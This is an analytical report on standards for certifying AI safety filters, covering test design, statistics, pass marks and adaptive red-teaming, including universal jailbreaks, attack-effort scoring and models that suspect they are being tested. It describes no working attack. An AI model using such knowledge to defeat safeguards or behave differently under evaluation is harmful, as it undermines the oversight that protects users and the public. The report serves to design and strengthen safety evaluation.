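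EN 18286 was also slow, taking nearly three and a half years from the Commission's request to citation. A process standard is no faster to write than a technical one, but it goes out of date more slowly, because a requirement such as "the provider shall test the system" applies to any model. A technical standard could last almost as long if it specified the test method and left the test items to someone who can replace them. Bisconti and Galisai suggest libraries of simulated threats that testers update periodically, and a rule written in advance that defines which changes to a system require a new assessment.

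Medical testing shows that regulators can set numerical requirements for a new and changing subject. The Commission has adopted a specification for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV and infection with SARS-CoV-2, a virus unknown before late 2019. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, it sets the number of experiments, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, the metrics to record, and the thresholds the test must exceed. This example shows that three-year drafting times don't rule out pass marks. The comparison is limited, though, because an attacker on a chatbot, unlike a virus, might study the specification and look for a way round it.

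### A model has many uses, a filter has few

Risk standards normally start from a product's intended use. Pouget and Zuhdi point out that a general-purpose model has no intended use, or only a very broad one. The same chatbot may explain a prescription and conduct a job interview, and an error rate that is tolerable in one task may be dangerous in the other.

AI medical devices support this explanation. Between 2015 and March 2020, 240 of them, more than half for radiology, received the CE mark, which indicates conformity with European rules, although no standard covered AI in medical devices. Pouget and Zuhdi attribute this to the devices' narrow applications and closed, well-defined datasets, which allowed regulators to understand the inputs and outputs. An assessor can judge such a device without a dedicated standard, but would find it much harder to judge a chatbot that way.

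Someone could measure a whole model's error rate on a thousand tasks and still not know which of them its certificate should depend on. This is a much weaker argument against certifying a safety layer. A classifier that detects requests about chemical weapons does the same task whether users want poetry or tax advice. The chatbot's use mainly affects how much trouble false alarms cause, since a chemistry department will trigger the filter more often than a travel agency. A standard could account for this by testing the false alarm rate on several kinds of harmless traffic.

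The EU's draft standards won't set technical requirements for chatbots, because they support the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the Act regulates general-purpose models under separate obligations. Even a strict robustness standard under Article 15 would not automatically apply to a chatbot's weapons filter.

### Did committees copy what they knew?

Process standards also had a head start, because companies were obtaining certificates to ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security long before chatbots. ISO has a common text from which committees build new management-system standards, and the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 borrows heavily from it. Of the 30 terms in the draft's section on management systems, 16 take their definitions from the common text and four more from the ISO 9000 vocabulary. Two annexes match the draft's clauses with those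 of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. The borrowing saves work for companies that already hold these certificates and for the firms that audit them.

The committee did make one important change to the ISO 9001 template, which includes customers' expectations in its definition of quality. The draft defines quality as compliance with the AI Act, so a company could not defend a weak safeguard by showing that its customers were happy with it.

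EN 18286 was probably ready first partly because JTC 21 could copy from ISO 9001, a familiar standard. Familiarity explains less about why the standards on accuracy and robustness are so late, since the committee had both on its programme and hasn't finished either. Product committees also have templates. The software-safety standard IEC 61508 assigns one of four "safety integrity levels" according to how dangerous a failure would be, and the level determines the performance required. Committees for cars and medical devices have adapted the idea. JTC 21 could copy from these standards as readily as from ISO 9001 if the methods for testing AI were equally settled.

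### Who may decide how many failures are acceptable?

Suppose that lowering a filter's cut-off would catch five more attackers but also block another 200 innocent users. Even with perfect laboratory measurements of both settings, a committee couldn't choose which to require without judging how much harm five attackers could do and how much inconvenience the public should accept to stop them.

Pouget and Zuhdi report that standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority to interpret the law. Some of the committees' critics agreed, including the consumer organisation ANEC and the digital-rights group EDRi, which argued that decisions with severe consequences for people's rights should stay within the democratic process. Both groups presumably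 wanted strict limits, so their position is good evidence that the worry about authority isn't just an excuse for avoiding hard requirements.

The evidence is about rights, whereas a weapons filter is mainly about safety, and committees have long been willing to set numerical limits for safety. But the filter's cut-off also affects what people may ask and read, so setting it is more political than setting a standard for cable insulation.

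Committees can define several levels of performance and let someone else decide which level a given risk requires. IEC 61508 links its levels to the danger of a failure. The engineering association IEEE published a transparency standard for autonomous systems in 2021 that, according to Pouget and Zuhdi, has five measurable tiers but gives little guidance on which tier suits which risk. A company could therefore meet the lowest tier and truthfully claim conformity.

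A public authority set the thresholds for the medical tests. The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power to adopt "common specifications", and the draft of EN 18286 lists them among the ways to demonstrate compliance. Pouget and Zuhdi recommended that the Commission consider using this power for fundamental rights. They imagined a rule that would trigger an investigation if a job-evaluation system's scores showed a consistent 20% gap between groups, with a lower limit for access to medical services. With better tests, the Commission could measure the drawbacks of each threshold more precisely, but someone would still have to choose one.

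### Do companies prefer paperwork?

Industry does much of the work on standards, and a company can always produce a document but may fail a test, so it would be natural for companies to steer committees towards documentation requirements. The European process gives some grounds for suspecting this. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, received a complaint about transparency and the range of experts in JTC 21. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve matters.

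None of this shows that companies blocked a pass mark. According to Smith, 17 partner and liaison organisations, including the trade unions, ANEC and a network of equality bodies, can comment on the committee's drafts. ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Not all companies gain from vague requirements, either. Pouget and Zuhdi argue that unclear rules in the EU's data protection law hurt small and medium-sized firms most, because they had to pay to find out what compliance meant. A small filter supplier with a good product might welcome a public test that it could pass but a larger rival might fail.

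To settle the question, an outsider would need to see from the drafts and the comments on them who asked to remove which numbers. If companies do prefer paperwork, a customer or a law that insisted on test results could change their minds. Better measurement won't, and it might make them more cautious, since an accurate test is harder to explain away.

### General methods first, thresholds later

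Bisconti and Galisai propose two layers of standards, so that pass marks can be set without one committee having to set them for all of AI. General standards would define test methods, the documents a provider must keep, and the format for reporting results. *Profiles* for particular sectors or applications would then choose from these methods and add metrics, operating conditions and thresholds.

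In their clinical example, the general standard describes how to test whether a model performs well on unfamiliar data and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. The profile for a tool that helps sort patients by urgency sets a minimum sensitivity (the share of people with the disease it detects) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). It also specifies how common the disease should be in the test population and requires confidence to match accuracy within named demographic groups. A profile for rail transport could use the same tests with different limits, so laboratories could keep the same tools and staff.

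The proposal deals well with the problem of many uses, and partly with the problem of authority, since people who know medicine would set the medical limits. Where nobody knows the right threshold yet, the provider would release the system in stages, to more users each time, and watch for early signs of harm. Bisconti and Galisai warn that the sector regulator and the digital regulator may each assume that the other is checking a particular safeguard. They recommend joint training and cooperation, which may not be enough unless the law also names who is responsible.

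Frontier models fit badly into this scheme because they belong to no sector. A hospital that builds a triage tool on such a model could use the clinical profile. But a public chatbot running on the same model answers questions about medicine, engines, contracts and explosives, and no health regulator supervises it. Requiring the chatbot to meet every profile would subject its developer to hundreds of thresholds, many of them irrelevant to most users, while exempting it from all of them would leave the most widely used systems without any numerical thresholds.

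Setting an acceptable miss rate is difficult, and for safety layers the type of harm is a better guide than the industry. Bisconti and Galisai write that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. That is true of a filter for rude language, but content moderation also includes filters for instructions on nerve agents, where a single miss could be worse than a wrong diagnosis.

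Their wording allows this, because profiles can be written for applications as well as sectors. One profile could cover filters that block requests for help with chemical weapons, and another could cover probes that detect cyberattacks, whatever product they protect. Each profile would need experts on that harm, who exist, and a body entitled to set the limit. It is less obvious which body that would be for a chatbot than for a scanner. JTC 21 could not add such a profile to its programme straight away, because in September 2025 the technical board postponed all new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request until the requested standards have been through enquiry, and the accuracy and robustness projects began only in August 2026.

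## What would a standard for input and output classifiers have to specify?

A profile for filters against chemical-weapons requests might begin, "The filter shall detect at least 95% of harmful requests." No laboratory could test a filter against that requirement, because it doesn't specify which component to test, what counts as harmful or where the test requests should come from. A filter that blocked everything would also comply. The table fills these gaps for Alder, the invented company that released its weapons filter whenever the filter flagged 70% of some old prompts. The entries are also invented, and a committee could reasonably choose others.

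| Item | Possible entry for Alder's filter |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Input classifier, output classifier and chatbot, tested together and separately |
| Harm policy | Written rules on chemical weapons, with decided borderline cases |
| Population | Harmless items: random requests from Alder's users. Harmful items: new requests written by outside chemists |
| Coverage | 20 languages; text, images and files; conversations of up to 50 messages |
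| Cut-off | The one in use in the product |
| Pass marks | Miss rate below 1% and false alarm rate below 0.1%, each with 95% confidence |
| Test items | Secret, and used for one test only |
| Changes | A list of changes that end the certificate |

### The classifier or the whole system

A laboratory can test a classifier alone by running it on a file of labelled requests. This test is cheap and easy to repeat, and a low score means the classifier is at fault. But users deal with the whole chatbot. If the main model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the classifier catches half of the rest, the system stops 95%, even though the classifier is poor. If Alder later switches to a main model that refuses only 60%, the system with the same classifier stops 80%.

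Whole-system results are also noisier. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds "a lot more sources of variance".

The boundary has to include what happens after a block. When Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocks a request, a weaker model answers it instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A test that counted every block as a success would ignore what the weaker model wrote. The certificate must also name the safeguards, not just the model. For example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with two different sets of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2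 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A system's overall miss rate depends on how much its layers' errors overlap, so it can't be calculated from separate tests of each layer. Suppose an input classifier and an output classifier each miss 10% of harmful exchanges, and either can block an exchange. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If they miss the same exchanges, together they still miss 10%.

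Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 5% of harmful requests use a code that neither classifier can read, and each classifier misses 10% of harmful requests overall. Each then misses about 5.3% of the uncoded requests. If those misses are independent, both classifiers miss about 5.3% of all harmful requests, including all the coded ones. That is about five times the 1% expected if all their misses were independent.

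If the system blocks an exchange only when both classifiers flag it, two classifiers that each miss 10% of harmful exchanges will together miss 19% if their errors are independent, although they will produce far fewer false alarms. The laboratory therefore needs to run the same items through every layer and record which layers flagged each one.

### The harm policy and the people who apply it

Human labellers have to decide what the filter should have done with each item before its errors can be counted. They do this by applying the rules in a written harm policy.

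Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 shows how much the definition of a false positive matters. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity and says the classifiers will continue to block some benign or borderline uses. It also says the new safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, and defines these as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". On a literal reading, a harmless request inside the margin is not a false positive, because Anthropic meant to block it, though the user who sent it would call it one. A standard could ask labellers whether each item is harmful and whether the policy requires blocking it, and report a separate false alarm rate for each question.

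Labelling mistakes can make a filter's measured false alarm rate much higher than its true rate. For example, a filter might detect 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones. If 1% of the test requests labelled "harmless" are in fact harmful, the filter will correctly flag nearly all of these, but the laboratory will count them as false alarms. It will record a false alarm rate of about 1.05%, about ten times the true figure.

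A minimum level of agreement between labellers would help, but percentages are misleading when harmful items are rare. Suppose two labellers read the same 1,000 requests and each marks 20 as harmful, with only 5 in common. They agree on 970 requests, or 97%, but two people who each picked 20 at random would agree on about 96%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the labellers' improvement on chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is about 0.23, where 1 means perfect agreement, so a rule that required only 95% agreement would accept very unreliable labels.

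The laboratory could drop the items on which labellers disagree. That would make the test easier, because requests that confuse people are likely to confuse the filter too. A standard should at least require the laboratory to publish how many items it dropped.

### Random samples from a defined domain

Alder's 200 old prompts came from its own staff, so the 70% figure applies to little beyond those prompts. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) describe a better test in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. They argue that the draft EU AI Act demanded a huge volume of documentation without any testable level of quality. They would instead require a precisely defined application domain, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a test on independent random samples from the domain.

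Their reasoning starts from how developers build these models. In classical software, a person writes each function and can sometimes prove it correct. A machine-learning model comes out of an optimisation process that nobody can predict in detail, so it may work on three inputs and fail on a similar fourth. They compare it to a knife that cuts the vegetables it was trained on and then fails on one variety of apple. They see no remedy except to measure how often the knife fails in a particular setting, such as private kitchens in Europe, and to accept that the rate may be different in commercial kitchens.

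No one can write down the probability of every possible input, so Nessler and colleagues define the domain by describing how a tester could collect one random sample at a time. The description must be clear enough that independent experts understand it the same way. For a medical scanner, it might specify the machine and how staff position the patients. The developers must know nothing about the samples beforehand, because any leak into the training process, even through an engineer's memory, invalidates the result.

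*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes an audit catalogue from the certification company TÜV Austria that includes these three requirements. The catalogue also covers other matters, from the development team's competence to monitoring after release. Auditors have used it on several AI systems in production, and the common faults included poorly defined domains and test data that had leaked into training. So the method is practical for at least some products. The catalogue isn't independent support for the theory, though, because Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms helped write it and TÜV Austria sells this kind of assessment.

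The statistical argument is hard to fault. A random sample supports a claim about untested items, which even a carefully hand-picked set cannot do. The first requirement is the difficult one for a chatbot.

### Can a chatbot have a defined domain?

Nessler and colleagues think typical first prompts are a possible basis for certification, because testers can sample them and judge the replies. But a test on random prompts does not predict whether a user who keeps rewording a request will eventually get a particular output. They make an exception for a surrounding system that ends the conversation when it recognises certain words or topics. This is roughly what an input classifier does, and a footnote warns of its typical fault with the example of Michelangelo's *David* being mistaken for pornography.

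For false alarms, Alder can meet the requirement quite well. Its domain could be "all requests that users sent to the chatbot between July and September", and a computer can draw a random sample from these. Privacy rules may limit who can read the sample. The sample will also contain a few harmful requests, so labellers still have to check what the filter flags.

The detection rate is much harder to measure. Suppose Alder receives a million requests a day and ten are harmful. A random sample would need about 300 million requests to include 3,000 harmful ones. Alder can't use only the requests its filter flagged, because the filter's detection rate on those is 100% by definition. The harmful requests it missed are among the unflagged ones, and if the filter detects 95% of harmful requests, labellers would have to read about two million unflagged requests to find each miss. Nessler and colleagues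 allow testers to sample critical regions more heavily, provided they adjust the results and justify the adjustment mathematically, but testers first need to know where those regions are. A second filter could suggest candidates, although it may miss the same harmful requests as the first.

In practice, someone has to write the harmful items, but a standard could specify how. For instance, 40 chemists with no ties to Alder might each write 50 requests for forbidden help, on subjects chosen at random from the harm policy. The detection rate would apply only to requests written this way, so it would be less informative than a rate for real traffic, but far more informative than Alder's 70%. The standard would need a separate test for attackers who adapt to the filter.

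*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that testing can refute a claim about an AI system's behaviour but never prove it, and that AI systems lack the structure that engineers use to calculate how much a test has covered. This objection holds for the claim that no harmful request will ever get through. A certificate can instead be limited to the claim that the miss rate on a defined population is below 1%, which random samples can support to a stated level of confidence.

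### Languages, files and long conversations

An average detection rate can hide a complete failure. A filter that catches every harmful request in 19 languages and none in a twentieth scores 95% if the test gives each language equal weight. An attacker can then get past the filter by translating a request into the twentieth language. The same problem arises with images, audio and files. A classifier that reads only typed text will miss a photograph of a handwritten request unless another component first turns the photograph into text. A specification should list every kind of input the product accepts and require a separate result for each.

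Longer lists of prompts don't test how a model handles harmful intent that emerges only over a conversation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends ways to design, run and report safety tests. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* recounts Anthropic's example of a romance scam, which a user presents as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but together they can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic therefore has a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

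If one mishandled reply fails a whole conversation, a model that handles 99% of replies properly would fail about 18% of 20-reply conversations, assuming its errors are independent. A standard therefore has to specify whether its pass mark applies to replies or to conversations.

Anthropic's other main criticism is of the refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model turns down. A model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly on it. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's objection that for a user in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests but leave out the operational details that would enable harm. It recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful compliance.

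These recommendations are about models, which can vary their wording, whereas a classifier can only flag or not flag. A profile for self-harm would need to specify how the system responds to a flag as well as the detection rate, because a filter with a perfect detection rate could still do damage if the system responds to each flag with a blank refusal, which is less of a problem for nerve agents.

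Long simulated conversations produce more text than experts can read, and developers increasingly use AI models to grade it. According to Kumari, Anthropic warns that these graders can miss harmful information and can score longer answers and models from their own company more highly. A grader might pass a dangerous answer because it contains a warning. If a grader misses a fifth of the harmful replies, the measured failure rate will be a fifth too low. Anthropic recommends checking graders against human experts, and a standard could require the laboratory to publish the results.

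### The cut-off and the pass marks

A lower cut-off raises both detection and false alarms, so both rates must be measured at the same cut-off. Otherwise a company could report detection from a strict setting and false alarms from a lenient one. If the product uses different cut-offs for different customers, the laboratory has to test each cut-off, or the certificate should cover only the one it tested. To compare products, a committee could instead fix the false alarm rate on a shared set of harmless conversations and compare detection at that rate, as Cunningham and colleagues did.

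When harmful requests are rare, most of a filter's flags can be wrong even if its false alarm rate is low. Alder receives a million requests a day, of which ten are harmful. If its filter detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, it flags an average of 9.5 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones a day, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. Staff who review the flags would read more than 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. Detecting every harmful request would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

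The share of flags that are correct also depends on who uses the product. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same filter with the same cut-off would be right in 49% of its flags. A standard should therefore set pass marks for the detection and false alarm rates, which describe the filter, and leave each company to calculate the share of correct flags for its own traffic.

Nessler and colleagues want to derive the pass marks from the risk analysis. They say ordinary risk management takes the likelihood of a failure as given, whereas they make it a target that the model has to meet. If Alder decides that one harmful request may get through every ten days, and ten arrive each day, the filter may miss 1 in 100. If the limit is one every hundred days, it may miss 1 in 1,000. The required rate also depends on how many harmful requests arrive. A service that receives ten times as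 many would let through ten times as many at the same miss rate, so a committee that cares about total harm would have to set stricter rates for larger services.

### How many test items

To show with 95% confidence that a filter's miss rate is below 0.1%, a laboratory needs to test it on about 3,000 harmful items without a single miss. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The laboratory can rule out any value of *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%, which means any value above about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the filter misses one item, the laboratory needs about 4,700 items to support the same claim, and if it misses two, about 6,300.

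A test that allows no misses would often fail good filters. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 harmful items without a miss. With 20,000 items and up to 12 misses allowed, that filter would pass 79% of the time, and a filter exactly at the limit would pass only about 4% of the time. Alder's limit for misses is 1%, so a test with 2,000 harmful items and up to 12 misses allowed would give nearly the same odds. Its limit for false alarms is 0.1%, so a comparable test would take 20,000 harmless items.

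Testing 20 languages separately would require 40,000 harmful items. A filter with a 79% chance of passing in each language would have less than a 1% chance of passing in all 20, if the results were independent. A committee could instead apply the main pass mark to the combined results for all languages and set a lower minimum for each one.

All of these figures assume that the test items are independent. If a laboratory takes 30 ideas and words each in 100 ways, it has 3,000 prompts, but the filter may catch or miss all 100 versions of an idea together. In the worst case, the test contains only 30 independent trials. If the filter missed nothing, the laboratory could then conclude only that the miss rate is below about 10%, instead of the 0.1% or so that 3,000 independent prompts would support.

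### Secret items, used once

Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy to certify AI systems on a fixed public test set, the kind researchers use to compare methods. Once a commercially valuable certificate depends on a fixed set, nobody can rule out that some information about it has reached the training process. According to Kumari, Anthropic likewise recommends new and varied test data, because a model can score well by recognising questions from its training.

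Repeated attempts make a bad filter more likely to pass, even if each test uses new items. If a filter that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that takes the test 20 times has a 64% chance of passing at least once. A standard could limit the number of attempts or require the company to disclose its failures. It should also restrict feedback. For example, the tester could tell a company that failed which languages its filter handled badly, without revealing the prompts the filter missed.

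Keeping the test items secret makes it harder for outsiders to check the laboratory. But the laboratory can publish its sampling procedure and release items once it retires them. A second laboratory that draws its own sample by the same procedure should get a similar result, within the stated uncertainty. This is a better check than rerunning the same items, which would reproduce any bias in how they were chosen.

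A model may suspect that it is being tested even when the test items are secret. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A small classifier is unlikely to recognise a test, but the main model might, and this could distort whole-system tests, where its refusals count towards the result. The written items should therefore look as much like real traffic as possible.

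### Which changes end the certificate

Nessler and colleagues designed their method mainly for "locked" models, which stay the same after the test. Safety classifiers are closer to "updated AI", which developers regularly replace with new versions. Any update may improve a model on some inputs and worsen it on others, and only a new test can measure the effect. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If each release had ended the previous version's certificate, the first certificate would have lasted twelve weeks and the second ten.

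Retraining a classifier, changing its cut-off or rewriting the harm policy directly affects the measured rates, so any of these changes should suspend the certificate until the laboratory has tested again. Replacing the main model doesn't change the labels of a separate input classifier, because that classifier reads only the request. It can change an output classifier's error rates, because the new model may word its replies differently. Adding audio input to a text chatbot creates an untested channel, but the results for text still stand.

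A company can check a small update with less labelling than a full test requires. It runs the old and new versions on the same live traffic, and labellers read only the requests on which the two disagree. If the versions differ on 400 requests out of a million, 400 labels are enough to show which version raised fewer false alarms and which caught harmful requests that the other missed. This comparison does not find harmful requests that both versions miss, but the update did not affect those. Small updates can add up, so the company needs to compare each new version with the certified one rather than with the previous one. Nessler and colleagues accept limited, controlled updates, under certain conditions, before a new assessment.

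The traffic can also change while the filter stays the same. New slang or a new group of customers may raise either error rate. Schweighofer and colleagues list a lack of controls for this kind of drift among the common faults they found in their audits. A certificate therefore needs an expiry date, even if nobody changes the filter.

### What the developers' figures measure

Frontier labs publish figures about their safeguards in system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and in launch posts such as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The table shows some of these figures side by side.

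| Developer and product | Reported result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average | Sessions with any trigger, justified or not |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch; likelier to trigger than Opus 5's safeguards | Unintended blocks in the first comparison, all triggers in the second |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 (Help Net Security) | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | All blocks, justified or not |
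| OpenAI, biological safeguards | "Early" recall of 93.5% | Key prompts from red-teamers on six tasks |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity blocked than on earlier models | Blocked activity |
| Google, Gemini (Kumari) | Separate assessments of content safety and advanced capabilities | The model's behaviour and abilities |

Fable 5's figure counts sessions, and a session can contain many requests. A filter with a 0.1% chance of triggering on each request would trigger in 4.9% of 50-request sessions, and so would a filter with a 0.5% chance in 4.9% of ten-request sessions. Without the typical length of a session, a reader can't tell the two filters apart, although the second interrupts users five times as often per request.

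The 55% drop in Fable 5.2's blocks came from early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, so customers who mainly do biology would have noticed a smaller improvement. If these were the only two categories, about three-quarters of the earlier blocks concerned cybersecurity. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. That may well be true, but the number of blocks can't confirm it. In Alder's case, where only 9.5 of about 1,010 daily flags are correct, a filter that stopped detecting harmful requests would produce only about 1% fewer flags.

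OpenAI's 93.5% is a detection rate, which Anthropic's block counts don't provide. It was measured on people trying to defeat the safeguards, and would probably be higher for plain requests. It also depends on how many attempts the scoring allows. An attacker who tried three different prompts would get at least one past such a filter about 18% of the time, if the misses were independent. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. That was a capability score, but allowing several attempts could change a filter's results just as much.

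To compare the AI labs' filters, a testing laboratory would have to run each one, at the cut-off in use, on the same harmless conversations and the same secret harmful ones, and count errors per request. The AI labs would also need a common harm policy for the test. Agreeing on one may be harder, since Anthropic's own policy on vulnerability hunting changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, less than three months apart.

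## How can a standard measure resistance to attackers who adapt?

A standard can require a laboratory to measure both the share of harmful requests a filter misses and the effort it takes to defeat the filter. The miss rate covers requests written before the test began. In *adaptive testing*, the tester rewords failed requests, tries again and keeps whatever works, as a real attacker would. Certifiers of smartcards and similar products have long scored attackers' effort, and a British public institute has begun to publish comparable figures for AI systems. These figures depend on who does the attacking and soon go out of date, so a standard would also need rules on test budgets, expiry dates and repairs.

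### Small miss rates add up

If a filter misses 0.1% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting at least one request through. The table shows the same calculation for other miss rates.

| Miss rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
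| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the attacker's chance of success below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the miss rate would have to be about 0.005%. To confirm that rate, a laboratory would have to test nearly 60,000 prompts without a miss.

An attacker's attempts are not independent. If an attacker keeps sending the same blocked request, the filter will probably keep blocking it, so 1,000 repeats may achieve less than the table suggests. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better, and can reuse a successful approach. Testing with a fixed set of prompts can't measure the difference between these two attackers, because the prompts aren't a sample of what either will try next. Published defences have often failed once testers adapted to them. The UK government's AI Security Institute writes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it has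 found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system it has tested.

An attacker may need more than one successful request to cause harm. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed, correct answers to nearly every question along the way, and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. If the project needs ten answers and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting each one in full, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. But the chance is this low only if the answers are independent, and with a universal jailbreak they aren't, because the same approach works on all of them. A standard therefore has to specify whether a filter fails when it lets through one answer or only when a single strategy gets most of them.

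### Scoring an attack in points

The Common Criteria are international standards for evaluating the security of IT products. Their manual for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022), contains a procedure for finding out what kind of attacker could defeat a product. The evaluator searches public sources and the product's design documents for possible weaknesses, then plans and runs a test for each one. The evaluator can add tests if the results suggest new ideas. Each planned test is written up in enough detail for a colleague to repeat it and get an equivalent result, so others can check an attack even though finding it depends on the evaluator's skill.

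The evaluator then scores the *attack potential* needed to exploit each weakness, using five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity for access, and equipment. More points mean a more demanding attack. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish defence procurement agency FMV, lists five bands for the total score: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. A certificate covers attackers up to a chosen band. At the strictest level, the product fails if an attacker with High potential or less could exploit any weakness in it. The evaluator also reports weaknesses that require Beyond High potential, but they don't cause a failure.

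Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two invented companies, now have filters that each flag 95% of the same 2,000 secret prompts. A tester with no special training defeats Alder's filter in three days, using public information. Defeating Birch's filter also takes three days, but requires a team of several experts who have the company's most closely guarded design documents. Both attacks need only an ordinary computer and an account that anyone can open. The ranges in the table come from a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices.

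| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (multiple experts) | 0 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) | 11 (critical) | 0 | 11 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) | 0 | 0 |
| Total without equipment | | | 1 | 20 |

Alder's filter gets the lowest possible total on these four factors, which puts it in the Basic band. Birch's scores 20, well above that band. Without the documents, Birch's attackers might need more than six months, which would score 27 (19 for time and 8 for expertise). The easier route still determines the result, because a product fails if even one attack scores within the chosen band. Birch's rating also depends heavily on secrecy. If an employee posted the documents online, the knowledge score would drop from 11 to 0 and the total to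 9, with no change to the filter.

Finding an attack can be much harder than repeating it. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), evaluators score the two phases separately and add the points. Adding them makes sense for a smartcard if each new card takes fresh work in a laboratory. But a chatbot attack that takes an expert weeks to find may take anyone else only seconds to paste, so a combined score would overstate the filter's resistance once the attack was published. A standard for filters should report both scores, and perhaps base the pass mark on the score for repeating the attack when it is already public. GlobalPlatform raises similar concerns about connected devices in its slides, which call attacks that scale "catastrophic" and note that the smartcard method hardly considers attacks made up of several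 parts.

### Hours of expert time

The AI Security Institute measures the effort an attack takes by timing its own experts. Its report compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The testers needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long. They used a publicly known weakness against the first system but had to develop a new attack for the second.

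The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That is generous, since the figure comes from one comparison between two systems on one topic. The report also found that some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that the same model was often much easier to attack on topics other than biology. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would mean that ability fully predicted resistance). A certificate would therefore have to name the topic as well as the system, and a buyer can't assume that the most capable model has the best safeguards.

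Under the Common Criteria, both of the institute's attacks would get the same score for time, since each took less than a week. A committee that applied the points table to chatbots would need to divide short times more finely, because an attack that takes 7 hours might well deter a casual attacker who would spend 10 minutes.

The institute published its advice on how developers should test safeguards on 4 February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

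1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what assumptions this rests on.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, from adaptive attacks as well as fixed test sets, and have third parties either collect or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new attacks will appear.
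5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and explain why.

The principles are voluntary and set no pass mark, so developers still decide how much resistance is enough. But a developer who follows them must produce evidence about the safeguard itself.

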